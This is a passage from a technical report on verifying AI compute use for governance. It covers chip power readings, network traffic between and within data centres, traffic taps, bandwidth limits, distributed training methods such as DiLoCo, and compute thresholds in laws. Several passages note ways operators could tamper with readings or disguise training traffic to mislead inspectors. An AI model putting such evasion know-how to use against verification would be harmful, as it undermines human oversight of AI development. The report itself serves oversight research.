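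Repeating the check helps if the errors are independent. The chance that a chip that isn't training is flagged k times in a row is then 0.0306ᵏ. Of 100,000 such chips, about 94 would be flagged twice in a row and about 3 would be flagged three times. A chip that is training would be flagged three times in a row with a probability of about 97%, so waiting for three flags would miss few training chips.

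The errors probably depend on the kind of job. A 3.06% average could mean that every job triggers a false alarm about once in 33 checks, or that a few kinds of job trigger one almost every time. If 3,060 chips run a service whose rhythm always looks like training, every check will flag those chips. Checks close together are likely to repeat an error, because the chip is usually still doing the same job. Spacing the checks over hours or days would help if the chip's work changed in between.

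An inspector could instead count the flags across the site and look for an unusual total. With N innocent chips and a false-alarm rate f, the typical variation in the count from one check to the next is

σ = √(N × f × (1 − f) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two chips. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and σ is about 54 chips. The 1,000 training chips would raise the total by about 960, which would be unmistakable. But with a correlation of only 0.01, σ rises to about 1,720 and the increase disappears in the normal variation. Chips that run the same model with the same software could easily be that closely correlated, since a software update or a surge in demand affects them all. The inspector would also need to know the site's normal false-alarm rate accurately, because an error of one percentage point shifts the expected total by 1,000 chips.

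These problems matter least for pretraining. A run on tens of thousands of chips would trigger flags on nearly all of them together for weeks, and an inspector could check whether the site's power meter showed the same rhythm. A fine-tuning job on eight chips would add eight flags to about 3,060. Adjusting the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms would also make it miss more of the small jobs.

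### Can an inspector trust the readings?

The chip's own power readings are accurate under normal conditions. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) compared them with external meter readings for two Nvidia cards and found an almost perfectly linear relationship. In a rougher check with a smart plug on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari found that each extra watt the chip reported during ordinary work came with about 0.97 extra watts at the wall.

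The readings pass through software that the monitored party may control. A cloud provider that monitors its customers controls the machines, so it can rely on the readings. A company that runs its own data centre controls both the chips and the software that reads them, so an outside inspector cannot be sure the readings are genuine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that chip designers built the existing counters for debugging, without protection against tampering.

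Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore hold only if the hardware protects the readings at the source, signs them before they reach the inspector and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring program. Building such protection into AI chips is difficult. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology. Hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture, so removing them could mean replacing millions of chips.

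*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a method that does not rely on reported readings. The inspector sends the chip cryptographic puzzles and uses its response times and memory behaviour to judge whether it is busy with a large job. Doing this without disturbing legitimate work is still an open problem.

A current probe doesn't rely on the operator's software, but someone has to install it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site, and that the probe would need protection from tampering. Developers may also object, because researchers have used similar measurements to work out a neural network's design.

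An inspector could limit the cost and intrusion by putting probes on a random sample of chips and using the built-in readings for the rest. On the sampled chips, the inspector could also check the two sources against each other. This would have to be done by comparing the timing of changes, since Gargiulo and Kulp's probe does not register a steady current.

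## What does network traffic reveal about each phase?

Pretraining on thousands of chips produces heavy, regular network traffic, but nearly all of it stays on cables inside the site. Someone monitoring external links would probably learn more from an RL run split between two sites than from a pretraining run at a single site.

### Networks inside and outside a site

The fastest links join chips in the same server or rack and run at terabits per second, according to *InfiniteHBD* (2025), which proposes a new design for them. Each chip's connection to the rest of the data centre runs at hundreds of gigabits per second. Meta connects its training racks to two separate networks (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024, *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale*). The back-end network carries the data that chips exchange during training, while the front-end network brings in training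 data from storage and carries checkpoints and logs. Other links connect the site to the internet or the company's other data centres.

| Network | Typical speed | Main traffic | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a server or rack | Terabits per second | Partial results for each layer | The operator; inspectors only with specially built hardware |
| Back-end | Hundreds of gigabits per second per chip | Gradients and other exchanges between servers | The operator; inspectors with equipment on site |
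| Front-end | Varies | Training data, checkpoints, logs | The operator; inspectors with equipment on site |
| Outside links | Often 100 gigabits per second per link | User requests and answers, datasets, finished models | The operator; the company that carries the traffic |

The networks inside a site have far more capacity than the links out of it. Meta's H100 servers have a 400-gigabit network card for each chip, so 100,000 chips would have as much internal network capacity as 400,000 outside links of 100 gigabits each.

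If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can observe the internal traffic too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists network bandwidth among the data that providers already collect for purposes such as billing and fraud detection.

### Pretraining traffic from the inside

During pretraining, the same groups of chips exchange data at every step. Gangidi and colleagues found that training traffic consists of a few large flows, or streams of data between two points. These flows switch on and off within milliseconds, and each burst can use the full speed of a network card. In Meta's jobs on 128 chips, each chip used only four connections on average for an all-reduce.

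Language-model runs are much larger than those jobs, but their individual exchanges are not. According to Gangidi and colleagues, even in a job on tens of thousands of chips, the largest exchanges involve only hundreds, because developers split the model in several ways at once. An observer who followed one exchange would therefore see only a small part of the run, and would have to link many overlapping groups of chips to find its full size.

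Other operators described similar traffic at around the same time. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a summary of a conference talk, reports that ordinary cloud computing produces millions of small flows, while in language-model training each server sends a few periodic bursts at about 400 gigabits per second. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, attributes the periodic bursts to gradient exchange. *RDMACell* (2026), which proposes a way to spread this traffic more evenly, still describes it as bursty and made up of very large flows.

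Newer networks can split a transfer across many cables, so a device on one cable would record only part of it. Llama 3's training software already divided the traffic between two chips into 16 flows to balance the load. Meta (2026) has since designed MetaRoCE, a protocol that sends the packets of each transfer over many paths at once. The total volume, timing and endpoints stay the same, so an observer could still recover the pattern by combining records from many cables or by measuring traffic where each server joins the network.

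Most training traffic travels only a short distance. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei paper on network design, analysed the training of an in-house mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters.

| What the chips exchange | Size of one transfer | Number of transfers | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial results within a layer (tensor parallelism) | 360 MB | 4,992 | 52.9% |
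| Results for parts of a long text (sequence parallelism) | 180 or 360 MB | 6,656 | 44.1% |
| Tokens sent to experts | 10.5 MB | 4,992 | 1.5% |
| Gradients between copies of the model | 712 MB | 64 | 1.3% |
| Outputs passed along the pipeline | 192 MB | 26 | 0.1% |

The first two kinds make up 97% of the traffic, but serving a large model to users can also produce them. Gradients are much better evidence of training, because inference does not calculate any. They account for only 1.3% of the traffic, but Liao and colleagues note that they usually travel the furthest. An inspector could therefore look for them on the long links between parts of the site, without monitoring the much faster links between neighbouring chips.

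### What crosses the site boundary

A pretraining run needs surprisingly little data from outside. If each token takes up about 4 bytes, Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion training tokens come to 22 terabytes. Spread over the 44.5 days of pretraining, that is an average of

22 × 10¹² bytes × 8 / (44.5 × 86,400 s) ≈ 46 million bits per second

which a home broadband connection could carry. The developer could also load all the data beforehand, in about half an hour over one 100-gigabit link. At the end of the run, the finished 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter and could leave over the same link in about five seconds.

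Checkpoints are larger than the weights, but they normally go to storage at the site. An internet provider might therefore see a large download, weeks of light traffic and a short upload. Many other kinds of work would look the same, including copying a video archive to a data centre and later retrieving part of it. Ordinary internet monitoring could miss a single-site pretraining run entirely, even though the back-end network repeats the same exchanges every few seconds.

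### The phases compared

The figures below illustrate the differences for a model with 32 billion parameters and 2-byte values. They are not measurements. The average rate of a repeated transfer is

R = 8 × V / t

where R is the rate in gigabits per second, V the volume in gigabytes and t the time between transfers in seconds.

In pretraining, each copy of the model produces 64 gigabytes of gradients per step. In a ring all-reduce among many copies, each copy sends nearly twice that amount. At one step every ten seconds, each copy sends about 100 gigabits per second. For RL, suppose the trainer sends new weights every five minutes and receives 8,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, with about 4 bytes of text per token.

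| Transfer | Volume | Interval | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining gradients, per copy of the model | 128 GB | 10 seconds | about 100 Gbit/s |
| New weights sent to an RL generator | 64 GB | 5 minutes | about 1.7 Gbit/s |
| 8,000 rollouts returned as text | 0.32 GB | 5 minutes | about 0.009 Gbit/s |
| The same 8,000 answers streamed to users | 16 GB | 5 minutes | about 0.4 Gbit/s |
| Fine-tuning within one server | None between servers | – | 0 |

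The first row counts only the exchange between copies. Splitting each copy among many chips adds much more traffic, as Liao and colleagues' figures show. The traffic also comes in bursts, which the average doesn't show. If 64 chips held one copy and each had a 400-gigabit-per-second network card, they could send the 128 gigabytes in 0.04 seconds. In practice, the exchange takes longer and overlaps with the backward pass. An observer who read the network's counters every ten seconds would still see only a steady load.

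An observer on the trainer's back-end network would see gradient exchanges that pause whenever rollouts run out. If the trainer and generator are at different sites, a 100-gigabit link between them would carry a five-second burst of new weights every five minutes. The generator's site would receive 200 times as much data as it sent back, because a 10,000-token rollout is only about 40 kilobytes. The ratio would be smaller in systems that return other data with the text, such as the probability of each token.

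By contrast, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes that a chatbot service sends out at least about as much data as it receives, because streaming an answer adds roughly 200 bytes of formatting to each token. At that rate, a 10,000-token answer takes 2 megabytes instead of 40 kilobytes. The service also sends its answers to many users, while the generator sends its rollouts to one trainer.

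Serving a model also produces traffic between chips. Meta notes that when a model is split across chips, delays between them directly affect how fast users get answers. But this traffic stays within one copy of the model, and its volume depends on how many requests arrive.

Fine-tuning produces the widest range of network traffic. Gangidi and colleagues confirm that a training job on fewer than eight chips in one of Meta's servers never uses the network between servers. Such a job still has to load a model and a dataset and save the result, but the model might already be on the server. Supervised fine-tuning on 256 chips and mid-training would both produce the same kind of gradient exchange as pretraining, but for a much shorter time.

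Data generation leaves the least distinctive traffic. Even if all 22 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3's reasoning models had come from another site, the text would have been less than 100 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry in under eight seconds.

### What encryption hides

Most traffic on a data centre's external links is encrypted, so the company that carries it cannot read the prompts, answers or weights. It can still measure the traffic's volume and timing and see which network addresses are communicating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* explains that data centres usually decrypt incoming traffic at a gateway inside the site, so a device placed after the gateway could read more.

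In a split RL run, repeated transfers of 64 gigabytes would suggest a model with about 32 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, or 64 billion at 1 byte. The number of transfers would indicate how many times the trainer had updated the generator. But a company that regularly backs up checkpoints to another site would produce similar transfers, and many other jobs may share the same link. The small return flow of rollouts would help distinguish RL from backups, if an observer could pick it out.

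One gateway may handle traffic for a whole data centre, which can limit what addresses reveal. A company that sends everything between two sites through a single encrypted connection would also mix weight transfers with backups and user requests. An operator could alter some of these patterns to mislead an observer.

Baker and colleagues point out that chips inside a site may also encrypt the data they send one another, particularly if they use Confidential Computing, a set of hardware features that protect data during processing. An inspector would then need the operator's keys to read the data, but not to detect the regular bursts of traffic from pretraining.

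### Tapping the links

A network tap copies or records the traffic on a link. Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap individual chips, because their links run at terabytes per second, use proprietary technology and sit very close to the chip. Taps between servers would be easier to build, because those links carry about 100 gigabytes per second and have more open designs. However, these taps would show less of the computation.

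Storing all the traffic is impractical at either level. A single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so Baker and colleagues expect taps to keep random samples or process the data immediately. They want to use the samples to check that a cluster ran only the code its operator declared, but they describe this analysis as an unsolved problem.

Recognising a phase might require much less data. A tap that recorded only the number of bytes in each hundredth of a second, using 8 bytes per count, would produce about 70 megabytes a day. The counts would show a repeating burst, but not whether it contained gradients.

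The device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* would sit at the site boundary and give inspectors only hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. The operator would store the data itself. Inspectors could later pick a hash and require the operator to produce the matching data for checks in a secure facility. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

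1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so 3,200 checks would detect false reporting in 0.1% of records with a probability of 96%.

A demonstration device is expected to cost about as much to develop as a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. The design uses existing components and should scale to sites with 100,000 chips, but nobody had tested the full system when the paper appeared in June 2026. The system also requires inspectors to ensure that no data leaves by another route.

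A boundary tap would work well for an RL run split between sites, since it would record the prompts, rollouts and weights sent between them. For single-site pretraining, it would record the data going in and any weights coming out, but not the training itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* therefore suggests adding taps inside the site.

### Tests of classification

The evidence that traffic can identify a type of work is still indirect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The classifiers used network bandwidth together with power, chip activity and memory bandwidth, so the result does not show how well traffic would work alone. They also distinguished AI training only from other computing and did not separate the phases of training. Accuracy falls when developers spread training across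 several cloud providers.

The taps that Baker and colleagues describe and the boundary device are still designs, and neither has been tested on different phases. The engineering papers provide some of what a test would need. For example, Tan and colleagues' recordings from 72 chips show how RL traffic differs between the generator and the trainer. But they made the recordings to speed up RL, and a test of monitoring would also need recordings of pretraining, fine-tuning and serving on comparable hardware.

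### Limiting the links

Inspectors could limit the links between chips so that large-scale training becomes too slow, instead of trying to recognise training from its traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes dividing a site into pods, which are groups of chips with fast links inside and very slow links outside. A pod of 128 chips could hold a large model and serve users, but it could not efficiently exchange gradients with other pods. Inspectors would check the network equipment and watch it with cameras, without access to the developer's code or data.

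In Scher and Thiergart's example, the gradients of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, so exchanging them every 6.2 seconds would require each pod to send and receive 131 gigabytes per second. Serving users with the same chips would require about 85 kilobytes of tokens per second, or 1.5 million times less. Training methods that communicate less would narrow this gap, so Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction in training traffic, to about 13 megabytes per second. Their suggested limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second would slow even that kind of training about a hundredfold.

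The limit might now be too low for ordinary serving. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* assumes 2,000 tokens per second for each chip in a large inference cluster. At Scher and Thiergart's 17 bits per token, a pod of 128 such chips would send about 4.4 megabits per second, not counting the formatting that streaming adds. Compressing the tokens would reduce this rate. Scher and Thiergart present their limit as an illustration and expect any real limit to change with the technology.

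Other uses would need exceptions. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days, so the proposal includes a switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, for example once every 48 hours. Models that produce images or video might need extra supervision or be unable to run at all.

Scher and Thiergart consider these limits highly feasible and expect them to take less than two years to develop. They think the equipment would be cheap because it could reuse existing technology, but inspectors and physical security would add to the cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates limits built into the chips as speculative and limits imposed by external equipment as achievable in the near term. It also describes an earlier idea, from a US government request for comment, to keep communication outside an authorised pod below 1 gigabyte per second. That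 limit is about 75 times the rate Scher and Thiergart think low-communication training might need.

The limits would slow some phases far more than others. Pretraining across thousands of chips would become impractically slow. Sending 64 gigabytes of new weights to an RL generator in another pod would take about six days at 1 megabit per second, so the generator would have to wait for the occasional fast transfers. A fine-tuning job that fits inside one pod, like Olmo 3's preference optimisation on 64 chips, would run at full speed. Data generation could also continue, but a pod writing 2,000 tokens per second on each chip would exceed the limit unless it compressed the text or saved it for the next fast transfer. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if generating training data came to use most of the compute and weight updates only a small part, their limits might no longer slow training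 much.

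## Can pretraining be spread over many sites, and what would still show?

Large companies already split single pretraining runs between buildings, and some have linked campuses hundreds of kilometres apart. Much smaller projects have pretrained models on servers that communicate over the public internet. Spreading a run makes each site smaller, but the run needs at least as much computation in total, and the chips within each site still work in sync.

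Developers spread training mainly because one site cannot supply enough power, or because they have unused chips elsewhere. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two cases, which leave very different traces: large companies that train across several of their own clusters, and communities that pool computers over the internet.

### Large campuses joined by fibre

A company can spread ordinary synchronous training over several sites by using longer cables. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) reports that Meta has trained this way since Llama 4, on about 100,000 chips in several buildings, with 11.3% of traffic crossing between buildings. Meta's next runs may span regions more than 200 kilometres apart, because power grids cannot support enough chips in one location.

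NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometres away in Ashburn, Virginia. Each site combined its own gradients before exchanging them with the other, which reduced the traffic between the sites. The job ran over 96% as fast as it did at a single site, although a signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back.

Google also trained Gemini across multiple sites, and OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to *Multicluster training*, a researcher's collected notes. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, to operate as one system. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility.

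Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites beside gas power plants with spare capacity. The run uses 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the training compute of xAI's Grok 4. A 4,800-kilometre fibre ring joins the sites, which exchange gradients after each training step of about 4.8 seconds.

The sites have to exchange the gradients of a model with 72 trillion parameters. At 6 million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites, each exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, so even if computing stopped during every exchange, a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

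Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power. Long links between sites add points of failure, and building across several states requires more permits. But requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid can take over 55 months, so several smaller sites may be ready sooner than one giant one. Epoch AI expects companies to split training runs that need more than about 10 gigawatts across sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

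### How DiLoCo works

Sites without such fast links have to communicate less. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method for this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for distributed low-communication training, and the method repeats four stages:

1. *Shared start.* Every site receives the same copy of the model.
2. *Local training.* Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others. Inside the site, the chips still combine their gradients at every step.
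3. *Averaging.* Each site calculates how far its weights have moved since the shared start. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
4. *Outer update.* The sites apply the average change to the shared starting weights, and the next round begins from the result.

For M sites, the last two stages are

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

w_new = w_old − η × Δ

where w_old stands for the shared starting weights, Δ₁ to Δ_M for the old weights minus each site's new ones, and η for the outer learning rate. This has the same form as an ordinary weight update, with a site's total change over H steps in place of a gradient. With η = 1, it simply averages the models. DiLoCo does better by adding momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' direction into the current one.

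If one exchange moves a volume V, S training steps require S × V of traffic when the sites exchange gradients at every step, and (S / H) × V when they exchange weight changes every H steps. With H = 500, traffic falls 500-fold, and Olmo 3's roughly 656,000 pretraining steps would need about 1,300 exchanges.

In the network example above, if the copies of the model exchanged data every 500 steps, each would send its 128 gigabytes every 83 minutes instead of every 10 seconds, which cuts its average rate from about 100 gigabits per second to 0.2. But each exchange would still be 128 gigabytes, which would take 17 minutes to send over a link of one gigabit per second, and in the original method the chips wait until it finishes.

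### Newer versions from Google DeepMind

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) removes most of that wait by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them at different times while training continues. This makes the traffic light and steady. But all the sites still have to keep the same pace, so a breakdown at one can hold up the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which each group of chips, called a learner, runs at its own speed. A central program on ordinary processors collects fragments of the model from whichever learners are ready, gives more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. In the tests, each of 24 fragments was due for exchange once every 24 steps, so some data moved at every step.

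The main purpose is to cope with failures. The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds. In the simulation, the system with eight learners did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 27% for conventional training, or 58% if conventional training could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. The team also trained real models under the simulated failures, but only on thousands of chips.

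*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected by links of 2–5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

The method can also use chips that happen to be free. In one set of experiments, a small run used four learners throughout and up to 16 when spare chips were available, as they might be at night. It finished in 62% of the original time for the same total computation. The learners can also run on different hardware, so a company could combine older and newer chips.

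Work on the method also continues outside Google. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, presented at ICML 2026, replaces exact averaging with approximate mixing between workers. This handles delays better, but the paper tested it only on models of up to about a billion parameters.

### Does infrequent averaging waste computation?

The evidence on whether pretraining can be spread over many sites is mixed. Douillard and colleagues found that DiLoCo with eight workers performed as well as synchronous training. In Google's 2026 tests, models trained with the decoupled version of DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

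Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reaches a less favourable estimate from the data in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Going from one node to eight, it calculates, has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, the penalty for n nodes is

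1.5^(log₈ n)

or about 1.3 for four nodes, 1.8 for 20 and 6 for 10,000. Epoch AI calls the last figure naive, since nobody has tested DiLoCo on that many nodes.

Both findings could be right. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a difference in loss too small to notice in benchmark scores can correspond to a lot of wasted computation. The penalty may also shrink for larger models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found that the method performed better relative to conventional training as models grew, but it tested models only up to 9 billion parameters.

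A frontier developer has another reason to be cautious about DiLoCo, which changes the mathematics of training. Li and colleagues write that Meta considers only methods that leave the mathematics unchanged, so that its researchers can still tune and debug their models.

### Pretraining over the public internet

Covenant-72B is the largest published internet training run whose compute is known. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained the model on the Templar network (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). The table compares it with two earlier internet runs, by the companies Prime Intellect and Nous Research, and with models trained in data centres. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the 6 × P × D rule.

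| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 82.1% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – |
| Covenant-72B (Templar) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | over 90% |
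| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | – | – | about 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

Covenant-72B took less than half the compute of Olmo 3's pretraining and about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. The published batch size and average number of contributors imply about 5,500 rounds, or at least 81 days.

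The participants used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) that compresses each update. Out of every 4,096 changes, a participant sends only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position, and saves the rest for later rounds. The whole update is then

72 × 10⁹ × (64 / 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits

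or about 2 gigabytes, 146 times less than the full set of changes at 32 bits each. A participant also has to download the updates of up to 19 others, about 37 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second per node, at which this would take 10 minutes. The 70 seconds they report would fit if the limit applied to each chip.

The last column of the table measures only the time lost to waiting, not any learning lost through infrequent averaging and compression, which is harder to measure. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but Covenant-72B scored lower on several other tests. As Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the models also differ in their training data and methods, so the scores do not isolate the effect of training over the internet.

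0G Labs (2026) disputes the record because it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over one-gigabit-per-second links. But parameter count alone does not show how much compute a run used, which also depends on the number of tokens. Another company, Pluralis, splits the model itself between computers, so no participant has to hold all of it. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of different chips, including consumer gaming cards. Shavit's monitoring scheme left such cards out.

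### Could internet runs reach the frontier?

Epoch AI thinks the technical obstacles are manageable but doubts that internet projects will gather enough chips this decade. Their largest runs grew about twentyfold a year from 2020, while frontier runs grew fivefold. At those rates the gap narrows by a factor of four each year, so a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. (Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half.)

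To judge whether that growth could last, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pool computers. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, a 100-day training run would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to build a gigawatt AI site that could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An internet project would need rewards on Bitcoin's scale to attract that much hardware. Large companies have little reason to join because they can afford more efficient data centres.

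### What happens to each signal

| Trace | Large campuses in step over fibre | Distant sites using DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Total chips and energy | About the same | The same or higher |
| Size of each site | Smaller, but often still very large | Can be small |
| Traffic between sites | Very heavy, at every step | Light |
| Step cycle in the power load | Shared by all sites | Separate at each site |
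| Readings at the chip | Training | Training |

Spreading a run over many sites hardly affects the evidence from chip sales. A developer who needs 100,000 chips still has to buy or rent them. If DiLoCo wastes a third of the computation, as Epoch AI's estimate for eight nodes implies, the run needs 50% more chips or 50% more time. Either way, it uses about 50% more energy.

Spreading pretraining over many sites weakens the evidence from buildings most. If 100,000 H100s were divided equally among eight sites, each would need about 14 megawatts of computing equipment, compared with an average of 157 megawatts for the sites in Epoch AI's database. Satellite analysts would have to examine many more buildings, and finding one of the eight would not reveal the size of the run. A participant in training Covenant-72B needed only one server. The evidence from buildings stays stronger when large companies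 link their campuses, since each campus can be among the biggest sites in the world.

Dedicated fibre can also leave a trace. Casper (2026), in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*, reports plans for more than 8,000 miles of new cable in the US, with Nvidia as an early customer. But observers can't tell from a cable's route which jobs will use it, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* notes that the company's AI network includes older cables it already owned. Google's four-region test suggests that DiLoCo may not need new cables.

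A single-site run sends almost nothing outside, so dividing it among several sites creates new network traffic at each site's boundary. This traffic is easy to detect when the sites train in step. DriveNets (2026), for example, supplied a link of 111,200 gigabits per second between two clusters 52 miles apart. DiLoCo's traffic is far lighter and could be hard to distinguish from a company's other transfers. It still differs from the traffic of an RL run with a distant generator, because DiLoCo sites send and receive similar amounts, while nearly all the RL run's data flows one way.

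Limits on bandwidth between sites would still slow the published methods. At the limit of 1 megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart suggested, one round of Covenant-72B's downloads would take about three and a half days instead of 70 seconds.

Each site's power draw still rises and falls with its own training steps, because its chips still exchange gradients at every step. With 12,500 H100s per site and the 30% drop in Ko and Zhu's model, the swing at each of the eight sites would be about 2.4 megawatts. That is the same 14% of the site's load as before, so a detector on the site's meter should work about equally well if the site does little besides training. It would be less reliable where training shares the power supply with a lot of other work.

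An observer of the wider grid would see a weaker signal. Eight synchronized sites would produce the full 19.5-megawatt swing, but by the square-root rule, eight independent sites would typically produce about 6.9 megawatts. Independent sites may also run at different speeds. In one of Google's tests with mixed hardware, the slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest. Matching cadences at two sites would therefore be good evidence of a shared synchronous run, but different cadences would not rule out a shared run that used DiLoCo.

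A spread-out run still lasts for weeks or months, though not every site has to take part throughout. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B at some point, with an average of 16.9 in each round. Sudden drops in power become less informative, because a failure in a decoupled system stops one learner while the others continue. In the original DiLoCo, all the sites pause together for each exchange, which adds a new pattern, but the newer versions remove this pattern.

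Chip-level sensors lose the least effectiveness when training is spread out, because a chip in a DiLoCo run does the same work as any other training chip. Rahman and Tajdari's tests included jobs the size of one Covenant-72B server. But inspectors would need sensors at every site, and would then have to show that many small training jobs belonged to one large run. This is easy for now with community projects, because they announce their runs, and Covenant-72B's participants registered on a public blockchain. A company's internal records would also show the connection, if inspectors had access to them.

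Distributed training lets many data centres act as one, so Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips through the supply chain to be more reliable than searching for secret sites. They add that if members might try to break an agreement, it may also have to cover fairly small data centres, such as those with 5,000 chips.

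## Which phases do laws and proposed agreements reach?

Laws that use compute thresholds generally count fine-tuning and RL as well as pretraining, but rely on developers to do the counting. Proposed international agreements would check the developers' figures independently. Most of their technical methods suit large jobs, so the agreements would cover pretraining much better than fine-tuning or experiments.

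### The revoked US order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, this total included compute used for pretraining and post-training but not for generating synthetic data.

The order also set a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for computing clusters with fast networking. About 101,000 H100s would reach that at peak speed, and at 41% of peak they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 28 days. This threshold did not depend on the training phase, because it measured a cluster's capacity rather than its use. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

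### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this threshold, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and that it enforces the rules with fines from 2 August 2026.

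The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to count. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which comes to roughly

C_total = C_pre + C_ft + C_RL + C_syn

where the four terms stand for pretraining, fine-tuning, RL and the generation of synthetic data.

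The guidelines do not discuss RL separately, but any computation that updates the model's weights counts, including the trainer's. Rollouts should count too, because developers have to include the compute used to generate private training data, even for samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

The total excludes evaluations, failed experiments with synthetic data, and exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it. It also excludes training reward models, which score answers during RL, and teacher models for distillation. Generating synthetic data that anyone can access is exempt too, so generating the same data counts only if the developer keeps it private.

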